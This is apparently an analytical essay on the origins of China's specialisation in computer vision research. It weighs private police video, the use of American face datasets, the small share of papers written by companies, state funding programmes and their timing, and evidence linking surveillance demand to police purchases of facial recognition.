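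Some facial recognition firms publish a lot of research. SenseTime had more than 600 papers at leading venues by mid-2021, but it grew out of a Hong Kong university laboratory that Tang Xiao'ou had founded in 2001, thirteen years before the company existed. Its research began before its police contracts. Counting papers can't show whether contracts lead to research or research leads to contracts unless the count follows the same firms over time, as Beraja and colleagues did with software. Their method would work for papers too, if someone matched the 919 firms to their publications and checked whether those with data-rich contracts began to publish more vision research.

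The study separates the effects of data and policy fairly well among firms with police contracts, because these firms all had a state customer but differed in how many cameras that customer owned. It also makes the two harder to treat as separate explanations for the country as a whole. Local governments bought the cameras, decided who could use the video, and paid firms to analyse it, so a firm's data advantage was itself the result of state spending. CSIS compares this to industrial policy through procurement, whether or not anyone intended it, and suggests that spending on surveillance may leave less money for other kinds of AI, such as language.

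In an earlier version of the study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) included a model of how state demand changes the direction of research and development. In the model, a surveillance state's purchases may promote growth but distort innovation. A distortion towards facial recognition would appear in the statistics as a national specialisation in it, caused by policy that worked partly through data.

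Vision was already the largest AI topic among Chinese academics by 2011, and China's preference for neural networks goes back to the 1990s. On either reading, the contracts in this study, which date from 2013 to 2019, could have strengthened the specialisation but came too late to have started it.

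## Which datasets vision researchers train on

The evidence mostly suggests that Chinese vision papers do not depend on images that researchers elsewhere cannot get. This can be checked because vision papers normally name the datasets they use. Chinese researchers have relied heavily on public datasets, many of them American, and the companies with the largest private collections write only a small fraction of China's vision papers.

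### Where the datasets come from

Two benchmark datasets have been especially influential in computer vision. American university researchers released ImageNet in 2009, and it grew to 14 million images. Microsoft released COCO in 2014, with 1.5 million labelled objects, according to *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021). Researchers use COCO to train networks to find objects in images.

Very few of the pictures in such collections come from China. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) traced the country of origin for part of ImageNet and for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, a similar collection. China supplied about 1% of the traceable pictures in each. These figures are rough, but they make it unlikely that China's own photographs mattered much to anyone training on these two datasets.

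In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured who creates the datasets that machine learning papers use. Using Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets, they credited 1,933 datasets, used 43,140 times in total, to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced each one. Datasets from twelve elite institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of all uses. The Gini coefficient had risen above 0.80, on a scale from 0 (every institution's datasets get equal use) to 1 (one institution's datasets get all of it). For comparison, the most unequal country in the World Bank's income data scores 0.63.

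Dataset use is at least as concentrated in vision. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined.

Bernard Koch said in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), that researchers may know of a dataset that suits their problem better but need a widely recognised one for their paper to have legitimacy. A Chinese laboratory with excellent private footage is under the same pressure, because reviewers cannot compare results from that footage with anyone else's.

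Vision researchers also often use datasets made for other tasks. In more than half of the vision tasks that Koch and colleagues studied, such datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use, compared with less than 27.4% in half of the language-processing tasks. A vision researcher can therefore often work on a new problem without collecting any images, so owning data should matter less for publishing in vision than in many other subjects.

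The location of the twelve institutions also fits poorly with the data explanation. Koch described the creators of widely used datasets as concentrated in North America. If supplying the data led a country to specialise in vision, the United States should do so, but its RCA for vision within AI is only about 0.8.

These figures stop in mid-2021, and newer ones suggest that researchers are relying less on the old image benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 papers from 22 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while COCO gained a new use as a test for models that combine images and text. Papers presenting datasets or benchmarks rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in 2025.

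China now makes many of the new benchmarks, at least in medicine. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical AI benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026, and found that 37% came from the United States and 32% from China. The Western dominance that Koch and colleagues found may therefore have weakened since 2021, but most of these benchmarks test chatbots rather than image models, and the survey counted releases from each country, not how often researchers used them. China's specialisation in vision is also much older than these benchmarks.

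### Chinese research on American faces

Chinese researchers could be using different datasets from everyone else without global totals revealing it. If Chinese papers accounted for a third of all dataset uses and relied entirely on Chinese datasets, datasets from twelve Western institutions could still account for half of all uses through papers from other countries. Ruling this out requires counting uses by the researchers' country.

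The researcher Adam Harvey has traced which institutions use datasets of images of people. Harvey (2021) explains in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* that he collected papers that cited a dataset, checked by hand that the authors would have needed to download the images, and mapped the papers by their authors' institutions. He left out papers that only mentioned the dataset or used a model someone else had trained on it.

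His strongest example is DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos that researchers filmed at Duke University in North Carolina in 2014. Eight cameras recorded about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes, so that researchers could study how to follow a person from one camera to the next. Private police footage should help most with this kind of problem, yet Chinese researchers were the main users of the American videos. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports 143 verified uses from China, or 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States.

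Users of the Duke MTMC dataset included Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, all of which supplied facial recognition software to Chinese police. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists their papers, most of them from 2018. For these papers, the companies used video of American students that other researchers could also download, though the contract evidence suggests they may well have trained their products on police video.

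Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had a similar history. Microsoft Research released it in 2016 as a public training set for face recognition, with about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people. It also published the names of another 900,000 people whose pictures researchers could look for on their own. According to Fortune (2019), the Financial Times found that companies including Alibaba, SenseTime, Megvii, IBM, Panasonic, Nvidia and Hitachi had used the photographs. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) adds Huawei, and notes that a Beijing company, OrionStar, won a 2017 competition based on the dataset.

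For one of the papers in *Microsoft Celeb*, researchers at SenseTime's well-connected joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong enlarged their training set by searching the web for names on Microsoft's list. They collected about 7 million more images of another 285,000 people, using a method available to anyone with a web crawler.

Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M down in 2019, days after the Financial Times reported on how companies were using it, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Duke removed its DukeMTMC videos the same spring. Copies of the datasets stayed in circulation, so the withdrawals did not show how far Chinese researchers depended on American data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study which found that these two datasets and a third withdrawn dataset appeared in published papers hundreds of times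 in the months after their retraction.

Harvey's *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data* (2021) covers 30 public datasets with 24 million photographs of faces. Most of the photographs came from American search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, while most of the research that cited the datasets came from China. Security cameras supplied fewer than 500,000 of the photographs, about 2%.

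Harvey chose public datasets, so he could not find papers that used only private images, and his method doesn't give the share of all Chinese vision papers that use foreign data. Researchers can also train a network on private images and use a public dataset only to test it. His counts therefore show that Chinese researchers published a great deal using public data, but they don't rule out a role for private data.

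### Face datasets made in China

Chinese researchers have built large face datasets of their own. The table compares some of them with American ones, using figures from *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | Origin | Face images | People | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's internal set, 2015 | US | 500 million | 10 million | Private |
| Google's internal set, 2015 | US | 200 million | 8 million | Private |
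| CASIA-WebFace, 2014 | China | 0.5 million | 10,000 | Public |
| MS-Celeb-1M, 2016 | US | 10 million | 100,000 | Public until 2019 |
| MegaFace2, 2017 | US | 4.7 million | 672,000 | Public |
| WebFace260M | China | 260 million | 4 million | Licensed to research groups |
| WebFace42M, its cleaned version | China | 42 million | 2 million | Licensed to research groups |

The two largest private face collections in the table belonged to American companies, so such collections were not unique to China. Chinese companies may hold larger ones that they have never described, so the table cannot show which country has more private data.

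WebFace260M came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company XForwardAI, with one co-author at Imperial College London. The team took a million names from MS-Celeb-1M and three million from IMDb, the American film database, and downloaded pictures of those people through Google's image search, not from Chinese cameras or apps. Qualified research groups can get the data by signing a licence, and nearly 400 had applied by the time of the 2022 paper.

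WebFace42M supports one step of the data explanation, because training on more images greatly improved face recognition. Zhu and colleagues trained the same network on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, with 5.8 million images, and on WebFace42M, which is about seven times as large. With the larger dataset, the share of true matches that the network missed fell from 9.88% to 2.98%. That implies an exponent b of about 0.6, twice Baidu's figure for ordinary image classification. Part of the gain probably came from the greater number of people in WebFace42M, which covered over twenty times as many.

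Images from the open web were also enough to train a model that could compete with those of companies. A model trained on WebFace42M ranked third among 430 entries in a face recognition test run by NIST, the American standards institute, one place ahead of the entry from Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The test used photographs such as visa portraits and police mugshots, so private street video might help companies more with recognising people in a crowd.

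### How many papers come from companies

If private data feed directly into published research, the companies that own them should appear among the authors. ETO lists the ten companies with the most vision articles from 2019 to 2024, and five of them are Chinese:

| Company | Vision articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1,578 | 85.9 |
| Alibaba | 1,398 | 73.4 |
| SenseTime | 967 | 139.0 |
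| Baidu | 891 | 79.1 |
| Huawei | 578 | 68.7 |
| Total | 5,412 | 89.2 |

Together the companies account for at most 5,412 of China's 201,008 vision articles, or 2.7%. This is an upper limit because the total counts any article with authors from two of the companies twice. Without all 5,412, China's share of the world's vision articles would fall only from 35% to about 34.4%.

American companies contribute a larger share of their country's vision articles than Chinese companies do. Microsoft, Adobe, Nvidia and Meta alone have 3,555 vision articles, equal to 5.7% of the American total. Some of Microsoft's articles come from its Beijing laboratory, so the real American figure is lower, but there is no evidence here that companies play an unusually large part in Chinese vision research.

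The calculation leaves out smaller firms. Megvii and Hikvision are not in ETO's top ten, so neither can have more than Huawei's 578 articles. If twenty more Chinese firms had 500 articles each, the company share would rise to only 7.7%.

The five companies' articles are also cited more often, averaging 89 citations compared with 25 for all Chinese vision articles, and they receive about 9.5% of the citations. Private data might explain some of that influence, but so might the companies' computing power or their ability to hire the best researchers.

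The count excludes university researchers who use a company's images without a company co-author, so 2.7% could understate the share of research based on private data. But a paper with a company's name on it doesn't always use private data. The SenseTime and Hikvision papers on DukeMTMC, for example, did not.

### From private data to public research

Under the data explanation, private data could still influence research indirectly, by helping companies grow. Students would choose vision because these companies are hiring, universities would appoint more vision professors, and the companies would fund university laboratories and suggest research problems. The resulting papers could all use ImageNet or COCO and list only university authors, so neither kind of count would show the influence of private data.

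Private data could plausibly explain part of China's specialisation in vision, but the effect would have to be very large to explain all of it. Outside vision, China has about 20% of the world's AI articles. Bringing its share of vision articles down to the same level would mean removing about 105,000 of them, nineteen times as many as the five companies wrote.

Some evidence supports the links between companies and universities. Xue and colleagues found that Chinese universities actively collaborated with Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. *Duke MTMC Dataset* reports that SenseTime funded a 2018 paper on recognising the same person across several cameras. *Microsoft Celeb* reports that Huawei and DeepGlint, another Chinese face recognition company, put up prizes of $5,000 and $3,000 for a 2019 competition. Seven of the 2022 WebFace260M paper's eleven authors were from XForwardAI.

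In the last three cases, though, the companies contributed money or staff, while the images came from Duke, from Microsoft and from Google's search results. Companies that had grown through skilled engineers or state contracts could have done the same without any unusual data. The stated aim of WebFace260M was to narrow the gap between university and industry data, which suggests that companies were not sharing much of their private data with researchers.

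Xue and colleagues also found that universities tend to work on efficiency, robustness and theory, while companies tend to work on deploying large systems. This is some evidence against the idea that companies set the universities' problems, although the finding covers all of AI and many countries.

A proper test would compare university laboratories linked to companies with a lot of private video to laboratories linked to similar companies with less, holding company revenue constant. If the indirect route is correct, the first group's vision output and the number of its graduates moving into vision jobs should grow faster after the links began.

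The direct route would be easier to check, because the database that Xue and colleagues built records who wrote each paper and which datasets it used. Researchers could use it to count how often Chinese papers train on private images and compare that with papers from other countries. Xue and colleagues reported trends for well-known public datasets but did not make that comparison.

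## State programmes for computer vision and their timing

Private images seem to directly explain little of China's published vision research, so state policy may explain more of it. Chinese ministries have supported computer vision since at least 2006, but nearly always alongside speech, language and robotics. The best-known measure, the national AI plan of July 2017, came several years after the specialisation first appeared in publication data.

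### From a programme to a paper

Grants affect research most directly. A professor who wins a computer vision grant can pay doctoral students to do the work, and their papers usually appear within a few years. Local officials and universities may also use stated goals, such as an accuracy target for face recognition, to decide what to fund, though the goals themselves come with no money.

A ministry can also name a company as the national leader in a field, or a state fund can buy shares in the company. Either step changes university research only if the company then hires graduates, pays for joint projects or releases data. Shared datasets can affect research sooner, because any laboratory can use them from the day they are released.

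| Date | Measure | What it offered vision | Other subjects it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Medium- and long-term science plan | A place among many research topics | Most of science and engineering |
| 2008 | Science foundation's programme on visual and auditory information | Grants | Speech, Chinese language, brain–computer interfaces, driverless cars |
| May 2016 | "Internet Plus" AI plan | Named goals and a promise of shared image and video data | Speech, language, robots, cars, chips |
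| July 2017 | National AI plan | Named goals | Nearly all of AI |
| December 2017 | Industry ministry's action plan | Accuracy targets for face recognition | Speech, translation, drones, robots, medical imaging |
| September 2018 | Science ministry's choice of SenseTime | Status as the national platform for vision | Four other companies, each with its own field |
| 2020 | Grant call under the 2017 plan | Grants, but no direction of its own | Theory, chips, applications |
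| August 2025 | "AI Plus" | General support for using AI | The whole economy |

### Support before 2012

*China's AI Ecosystem* (Johansson, 2022) traces state support for AI back to the National Medium- and Long-Term Plan for science and technology, which ran from 2006 to 2020 and came with an estimated $75 billion for research. One of its many topics was "intelligent sensing", which covered computers that understand images and human language, process Chinese text and identify people from their physical features. The plan's biggest efforts were megaprojects that included chips, passenger aircraft, nuclear reactors and a moon probe. The nearest of these to computer vision was a system for observing the Earth in high resolution. The plan was so broad that a university could cite it in support of research in most of science, including vision.

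In 2008 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, opened a programme called Cognitive Computation of Visual and Auditory Information. In its call for proposals, *重大研究计划“视听觉信息的认知计算”2008年度项目指南* (2008), the foundation aimed to improve computers' understanding of unstructured images, speech and text. The programme therefore involved both causes that Klinger and colleagues suggest, unstructured data and targeted policy, and it began four years before the landmark ImageNet paper.

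Vision was one of the call's four research areas. The others were speech, the Chinese language, and methods that combine several senses or connect a computer to the brain. The foundation wanted the results combined in a driverless car that could travel about 2,000 kilometres of motorway with a person in control for less than 3% of the distance. The larger grants in 2008 were for internet search across text and images, understanding web text, spoken dialogue, brain–computer interfaces, drivers' attention and driverless cars. None was for vision alone, although driverless cars need it to read traffic signs and avoid pedestrians.

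NSFC's *2008 Annual Report* confirms the date and the first year's budget. The foundation received 236 applications and funded 27 of them with 33 million yuan (about $5 million), slightly less than the 35 million it had planned. The success rate was 11%, compared with 18% for ordinary grants in the information sciences, and the average grant of 1.2 million yuan was four times the ordinary size. The central government gave NSFC 5.36 billion yuan that year, according to JST's *中国国家自然科学基金委員会（NSFC）の概要*, a Japanese science agency's overview, so the programme accounted for only about 0.6% of that funding.

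NSFC's *“视听觉信息的认知计算”重大研究计划2014年度项目指南* (2014), a new call for proposals, reports that by June 2014 the foundation had funded 59 small projects, 23 larger ones and two integration projects that combined earlier results. Central South University lists one of the integration projects, on driverless cars, at 15 million yuan for 2013 to 2016. If the other integration project received the same amount, and the rest received the standard amounts from 2008, the total by then was about 129 million yuan. The 2014 call offered another 26 million or so, for grants ending in December 2017. That makes roughly 155 million yuan in ten years, or about 15 million a year.

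This funding is too small to explain China's output of vision papers directly. If half the money had gone to vision, and every 308,000 yuan (the average ordinary grant in the information sciences) had paid for five papers, the programme would have produced about 120 vision papers a year, or 4% of the roughly 3,000 that Chinese academics wrote in 2011. It could have had a larger influence by training people who later ran their own laboratories, but that would have taken most of a decade.

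Ordinary grants probably paid for more vision research than the special programme did. In 2008, NSFC gave 295 million yuan to ordinary projects in the information sciences. If a tenth of that went to vision, a share assumed only for illustration, it would nearly equal what the special programme gave to all its subjects combined. Researchers choose their own topics for ordinary grants, so the money mostly funds work they already want to do.

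Other state programmes also supported vision, but their titles can be misleading. Peking University credits the National Basic Research Program with funding work on compressing and analysing huge amounts of video. The 863 programme, for example, which the government set up in 1986 to develop high technology, had 82 million yuan for "intelligent sensing and advanced computing", according to its call for proposals, *863计划信息技术领域2008年度专题课题申请指南* (2008). This was more than twice what NSFC gave its new programme, but the priorities were computer architecture, memory devices, storage and software, and did not mention vision.

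### The plans of 2016 and 2017

In May 2016 four government agencies issued an AI plan as part of "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, as translated by CSET, puts computer vision first in a list of key technologies, ahead of speech, biometrics and language. The plan also encouraged security companies to work with internet companies on recognising images and video. It referred to existing budgets for funding and gave no amount for vision.

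The promise that could have changed research most was to build large libraries of training data, including images and video, that would be "open to society". Through these libraries, policy would have created the kind of data advantage that the data explanation depends on. There is little sign that this happened in face recognition, where Chinese researchers kept using American datasets and pictures from the open web.

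The national plan followed in July 2017. Ding reports that two professors who advised on it described the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, over the champion Lee Sedol as China's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo's success did not involve recognising images of the world, and the resulting plan did not centre on vision either. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), natural language processing has its own heading as one of eight key technologies, while vision appears within broader topics such as "cross-media sensing", robots and driverless vehicles.

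The central government also left much of the work to others. Johansson describes the plan as more a signal to local governments to support AI than a programme run from Beijing. A provincial official could respond equally well by funding a vision laboratory, a chip factory or a robotics park.

The industry ministry's action plan of December 2017 was more precise and set targets for 2020. The table lists some of these targets from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

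| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in complex, moving scenes | Detect over 97% of faces and recognise over 90% correctly |
| Recognition of spoken Chinese | 96% accuracy on average, and over 92% from five metres away |
| Translation between Chinese and English | Over 85% accuracy |
| Diagnosis from medical images | Detect over 95% of common diseases, with under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives |

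If a system detects 97% of faces and correctly recognises 90% of those, it identifies 87% of the people in view. That may be easy or very hard, depending on whether the system has to choose among a hundred people or a million, and the ministry did not specify a number. The medical target is inconsistent if its figures describe the same cases, because a system with under 1% false negatives detects more than 99%. Companies can learn from such loose goals which products the state wants, but university researchers get little to work on.

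### The companies the ministry chose

On 20 September 2018 the science ministry chose SenseTime to build a national open platform for what SenseTime calls "intelligent vision". Other developers can build applications on such a platform. An article by the business research company EqualOcean, *Sensetime, the MVP of China's Computer Vision Startups*, lists the four earlier choices: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

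Ten more companies joined China's national open AI platforms in August 2019, including Hikvision for video and Megvii for images, according to EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*. The science ministry issued guidance for the platforms that summer to carry out the 2017 plan, as CSET's *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance* shows.

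Three of the fifteen platforms were for vision in general, and a fourth, Tencent's, was for medical images. This is the clearest case of the state singling out vision as a field. But it came in the last months covered by the 2018 study, and it gave status to companies, which write only a small fraction of China's vision papers.

### Vision in later programmes

Computer vision stopped being a separate funding category when large research grants arrived under the 2017 plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for 2020 projects, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (2020), offered 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks, 17 times as much as NSFC's vision and hearing programme had given out in 2008. The call's five main directions were big data, cross-media intelligence, groups of cooperating agents, human–machine systems and autonomous systems.

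The call may still have favoured vision through its matching-fund requirement. Each project on general technologies or applications had to bring at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state. A laboratory working with a rich company could meet that condition more easily than one working on, say, formal logic. China had several well-funded vision companies by 2020, so even a formally neutral programme could have sent extra money to the laboratories working with them.

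In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, introduced AI Plus, a strategy for spreading AI through the economy and society by 2035. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, includes a timeline of this and other recent measures. A state-backed venture capital fund of 60 billion yuan for AI started in January 2025, and two months later the government was preparing a fund of 1 trillion yuan for advanced technology companies. The timeline has many entries on chips, language models and robots for 2025 and January 2026, but none on a programme for computer vision.

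The state may continue to fund vision research through programmes for other technologies. China's internet regulator has proposed adding brain–computer interfaces and "embodied AI", which controls robots and other machines in the physical world, to the next five-year plan. Robots need to see, so some of the funding for embodied AI would go to vision research. NSFC supported a similar combination in 2008, in a single programme that covered image understanding, brain–computer interfaces and driverless cars.

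### The timing test

The 2017 plan cannot have caused a specialisation that existed before 2012. It also cannot explain much of what Klinger and colleagues measured after 2012, because the papers they studied end around 2018. Even if researchers had changed subjects immediately, only about the last year of papers could have shown it.

There is no clear sign that the plan later increased the number of papers. Elsevier's counts imply that China's output of vision papers grew by about 14% a year between 2011 and 2017, and ETO's counts imply about 15% a year between 2019 and 2024. The two sources define vision differently, and neither growth rate would capture a jump in 2018, but growth should have risen by more than this if the plan had drawn large numbers of researchers into vision. China's relative specialisation in vision also stayed level after 2019, when grants under the plan should have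 been producing papers.

Patents did rise sharply at about the time that would be expected if the plan had an effect. Rodriguez and colleagues counted nine times as many Chinese vision patent documents in 2019 as in 2016. But the plan may have encouraged companies and universities to patent more of their work, which does not require much more research.

AI policy began before the national plan, however. Ding points out that local governments and companies were already making their own AI plans. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out. The central government had also made AI one of its 69 main tasks for new industries in 2016. Counting these measures, serious support began a year or two earlier, which is still much too late to explain China's specialisation.

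The 2006 science plan and NSFC's 2008 programme came early enough to have contributed to China's specialisation in computer vision. The NSFC programme's first grants lasted three or four years, so papers from them could have started to appear around 2009, and by 2011 vision was the largest AI topic among Chinese academics. Both measures came too late to explain China's preference for neural networks, which dates from the 1990s. The 863 programme began early enough, but that alone doesn't show that it funded neural networks.

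The state measures early enough to have started the specialisation were also the weakest. Ding notes that AI was not an explicit long-term state priority, and had no substantial funding of its own, until shortly before the national plan. Policy could therefore have started the specialisation only if modest grants had a large effect, perhaps because the field was still small enough for a few new laboratories to make a difference.

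### Subjects that had the same support

If state programmes caused the specialisation in vision, they should have had similar effects on the other subjects they supported. Natural language processing was in the 2006 plan, the 2008 programme, both AI plans and the 2017 targets. NSFC also paid for shared data on the Chinese language. In its 2008 call, it asked for a database of at least 50,000 words and an annotated collection of texts with at least 10 million characters. Yet China's share of the world's articles on language processing is well below its share of all AI articles.

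The policy explanation fits driverless cars even less well. They were the final goal of the 2008 programme. In 2014 NSFC required applicants for its main driverless-car grants to enter a national competition, and their results counted in the review. The science ministry later gave Baidu a national platform for driverless cars. But China's share of articles on autonomy is also low. Robotics had its own national plan from April 2016, which aimed to make 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020, but China's share of robotics articles is almost exactly its average for AI.

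Some of this research may be classified as computer vision in the publication data. For example, a driverless-car grant could fund a paper on recognising traffic signs. If so, the programmes helped vision more than their titles suggest, and the low share for autonomy partly reflects how ETO classifies papers.

The 2008 programme may also have rewarded different results in different fields. For image research, NSFC asked for papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading vision journal. It also asked speech researchers to publish in leading international journals. Its goals for language were the Chinese database, better search and software tools, and did not mention international papers. Equal funding could therefore have led to more English-language papers on vision than on language. This is the best defence of the policy explanation,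 but it rests on a programme that spent perhaps 15 million yuan a year, and it also predicts that China should specialise in speech.

### Whether plans follow existing strengths

Governments often endorse work that is already going well. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council described China as "Leading the world in voice recognition and visual recognition technologies", so that strength cannot be the result of the plan.

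The later measures show the same order of events. Ding reports that the industry ministry brought together the top 30 companies to develop the indicators in its action plan, so companies already good at face recognition could have helped set the targets for it. In November 2018, less than a year after that plan, Chinese algorithms took the top five places in NIST's face recognition test. According to China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018), the winner, Yitu, had won for the third time in a row. SenseTime had been profitable since 2017, and investors valued it at more than $4.5 billion three months before the ministry chose it for what China Daily calls the "national team".

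MERICS gives policy more credit, attributing the fame of SenseTime and Megvii to government support and global links. Both accounts can be right, because support can strengthen a company that was already successful. The ministry's choice may have made it easier for SenseTime to hire graduates or win contracts, but it cannot explain how SenseTime became successful enough to be chosen.

The plans supported weak subjects as well as strong ones. In 2017 the State Council listed China's weaknesses, including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and asked for work on them. The science ministry's 2020 call had a separate direction for sensors and chips. Funding weak subjects should reduce specialisation in strong ones, which might be one reason vision's share of Chinese AI research fell slightly after 2019.

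Grants from an earlier programme in 2008 might also have created a strength that the State Council's 2017 plan recognised. Ruling that out would require knowing what the recipients would have done without the grants.

### Measuring the effect of a programme

Comparing the winners of NSFC's 2008 competition with the best of the rejected applicants would largely isolate the effect of the grant, because it would remove most of the difference in talent and interest. Reviewers accepted 27 applications and rejected 209, some of which must have been nearly as good as those accepted.

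Twenty-seven winners and 27 near misses make a small sample for measuring the grant's effect on publications. If applicants publish an average of four vision papers in the next three years, with a standard deviation of four, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 1.1 papers. The grant would then have to add more than two papers per project, over half the usual output, to be distinguishable from chance. With all 84 projects funded by mid-2014 and as many near misses, an extra 1.2 papers would be enough.

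Such a study would still miss researchers who moved into vision because of the programme but never applied to it. Comparing subjects would help detect this effect. If the programme drew people in, China's share of world papers should have risen faster in the subjects it funded than in similar ones it left out, such as databases or computer graphics, but only after 2008.

The study of police contracts by Beraja and colleagues is the closest existing model, but it measured how video affected software, not how grants or plans affected research papers. If provinces adopted local AI plans at different times, researchers could do a similar study of papers. They could compare the number of vision papers from each province's universities before and after its plan, using papers on databases from the same universities to account for general growth in funding.

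## Surveillance and military demand as a spur to vision research

Chinese police forces have bought a great deal of computer vision technology, though ministries set aside little grant money for the field. Customers can influence research without any plan or grant, because firms hire people who can build what customers order. Police contracts may also have given firms video to train their models on, but demand could have influenced research even without that video.

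### The camera programmes

Camera networks create demand for vision software because they record far more video than officers can watch. China's two best-known programmes are Skynet and Sharp Eyes. Skynet began in the mid-2000s and mainly covered cities. Sharp Eyes extended coverage to small towns and villages from the mid-2010s, and the government wanted to cover all important public places by 2020.

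Local police agencies bought an average of 2,118 high-resolution cameras per prefecture per quarter, according to *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). Multiplying that by the 8,167 combinations of prefecture and quarter in the data gives about 17 million cameras in roughly six years. This total is uncertain, because the same multiplication gives almost 20,000 episodes of political unrest, about twice the number in the text of the study. The standard deviation of camera purchases was six times the average, so a few prefectures must have bought far more than the rest.

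Skynet started early enough to have influenced Chinese research by 2011, when vision was already the largest AI topic among Chinese academics. But early camera networks may have created little demand for vision software, because police in 2006 could not buy software that reliably recognised a face in a crowd. Garcia and Katirai (2026) argue in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* that for decades AI performed too poorly even for reliable commercial use.

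### From local unrest to police purchases

In the first half of *AI-tocracy*, the economists tested whether police buy more facial recognition after political unrest. They used the procurement records from the earlier study of police data and added 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. These came from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. The regression was:

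A_i,t+1 = β·U_it + α_t + γ_i + δ_t·X_i + ε_it

U_it is the amount of unrest in prefecture i in quarter t, and A_i,t+1 is how much facial recognition technology the prefecture's police bought in the next quarter, measured in contracts. α_t and γ_i play the same role as in the earlier study, but for prefectures instead of firms. X_i covers local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, whose effects can change over time.

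When unrest rose by one standard deviation, facial recognition contracts then rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. This means that 18.5 more episodes of unrest in one quarter led to about 0.7 more contracts in the next. For cameras, the increase was about 0.43 standard deviations.

Something else, such as a wave of factory closures, might cause both unrest and police spending, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people from a protest but has no obvious effect on what the police buy three months later. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. With this method, the estimated effect on contracts rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

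The higher figure depends on how the method randomly splits the data. Over 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the original 0.20. The weather test therefore supports the idea that unrest leads to purchases, but gives little reason to think the effect is larger than the simple regression estimate.

Unrest also explains only a small part of police demand. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest and signed 1.7 police contracts per quarter. At 0.04 contracts per episode, unrest accounts for about 5% of the contracts, or 10% with the higher weather estimate. Police presumably signed most of the others for reasons such as crime, traffic and the national camera programmes.

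Police may keep buying facial recognition because it seems to limit unrest. In places where police had already bought one standard deviation more of it than average, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest, though this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero in the simplest version of the analysis. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

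### From purchases to software

The second half of the study follows firms after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. The table shows how many extra software products they had released two years later, with standard errors in brackets. The last three rows compare them with firms whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with similar unrest.

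| Comparison | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| With firms that had no contract | 10.7 (3.7) | 5.1 (2.4) |
| With firms that had another government contract | 9.8 (3.4) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| The same, adjusted for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (3.8) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| The same, adjusted, with unrest predicted from the weather | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.6 (0.6) |

Beraja and colleagues describe the first result as a 48.6% increase in software. Adjusting for firm size and contract value more than halves the advantage over other government contracts, and in the third row that advantage is no longer distinguishable from zero. If larger firms won the police contracts, the adjustment rightly removes growth they would have had anyway, but if police contracts were worth more, it removes part of the effect of having the police as a customer. As in the earlier study, the controls are combined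 in a single index, so the table does not show the effect of each separately.

Police work was also steady enough for firms to support permanent staff and keep hiring vision graduates. The 1,095 firms with at least one police contract averaged nearly 26 each between 2013 and 2019.

For China to become more specialised, though, vision has to grow faster than other subjects. The economists checked whether facial recognition firms without contracts lost out, for example because contracted firms hired their engineers, and found no sign of it. They had no data on firms in other fields, so they could not test whether police demand drew people away from language or robotics. Like the earlier study, theirs measured software, not research papers. They explicitly do not claim that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from political repression.

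### Surveillance topics in vision papers

If police demand strongly influenced what researchers publish, Chinese vision papers should lean towards surveillance. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, tested this with about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They trained a language model to find the tasks named in each title and abstract, then counted papers on six of them:

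- recognising faces
- recognising the same person in different places or videos (person re-identification)
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting people in crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

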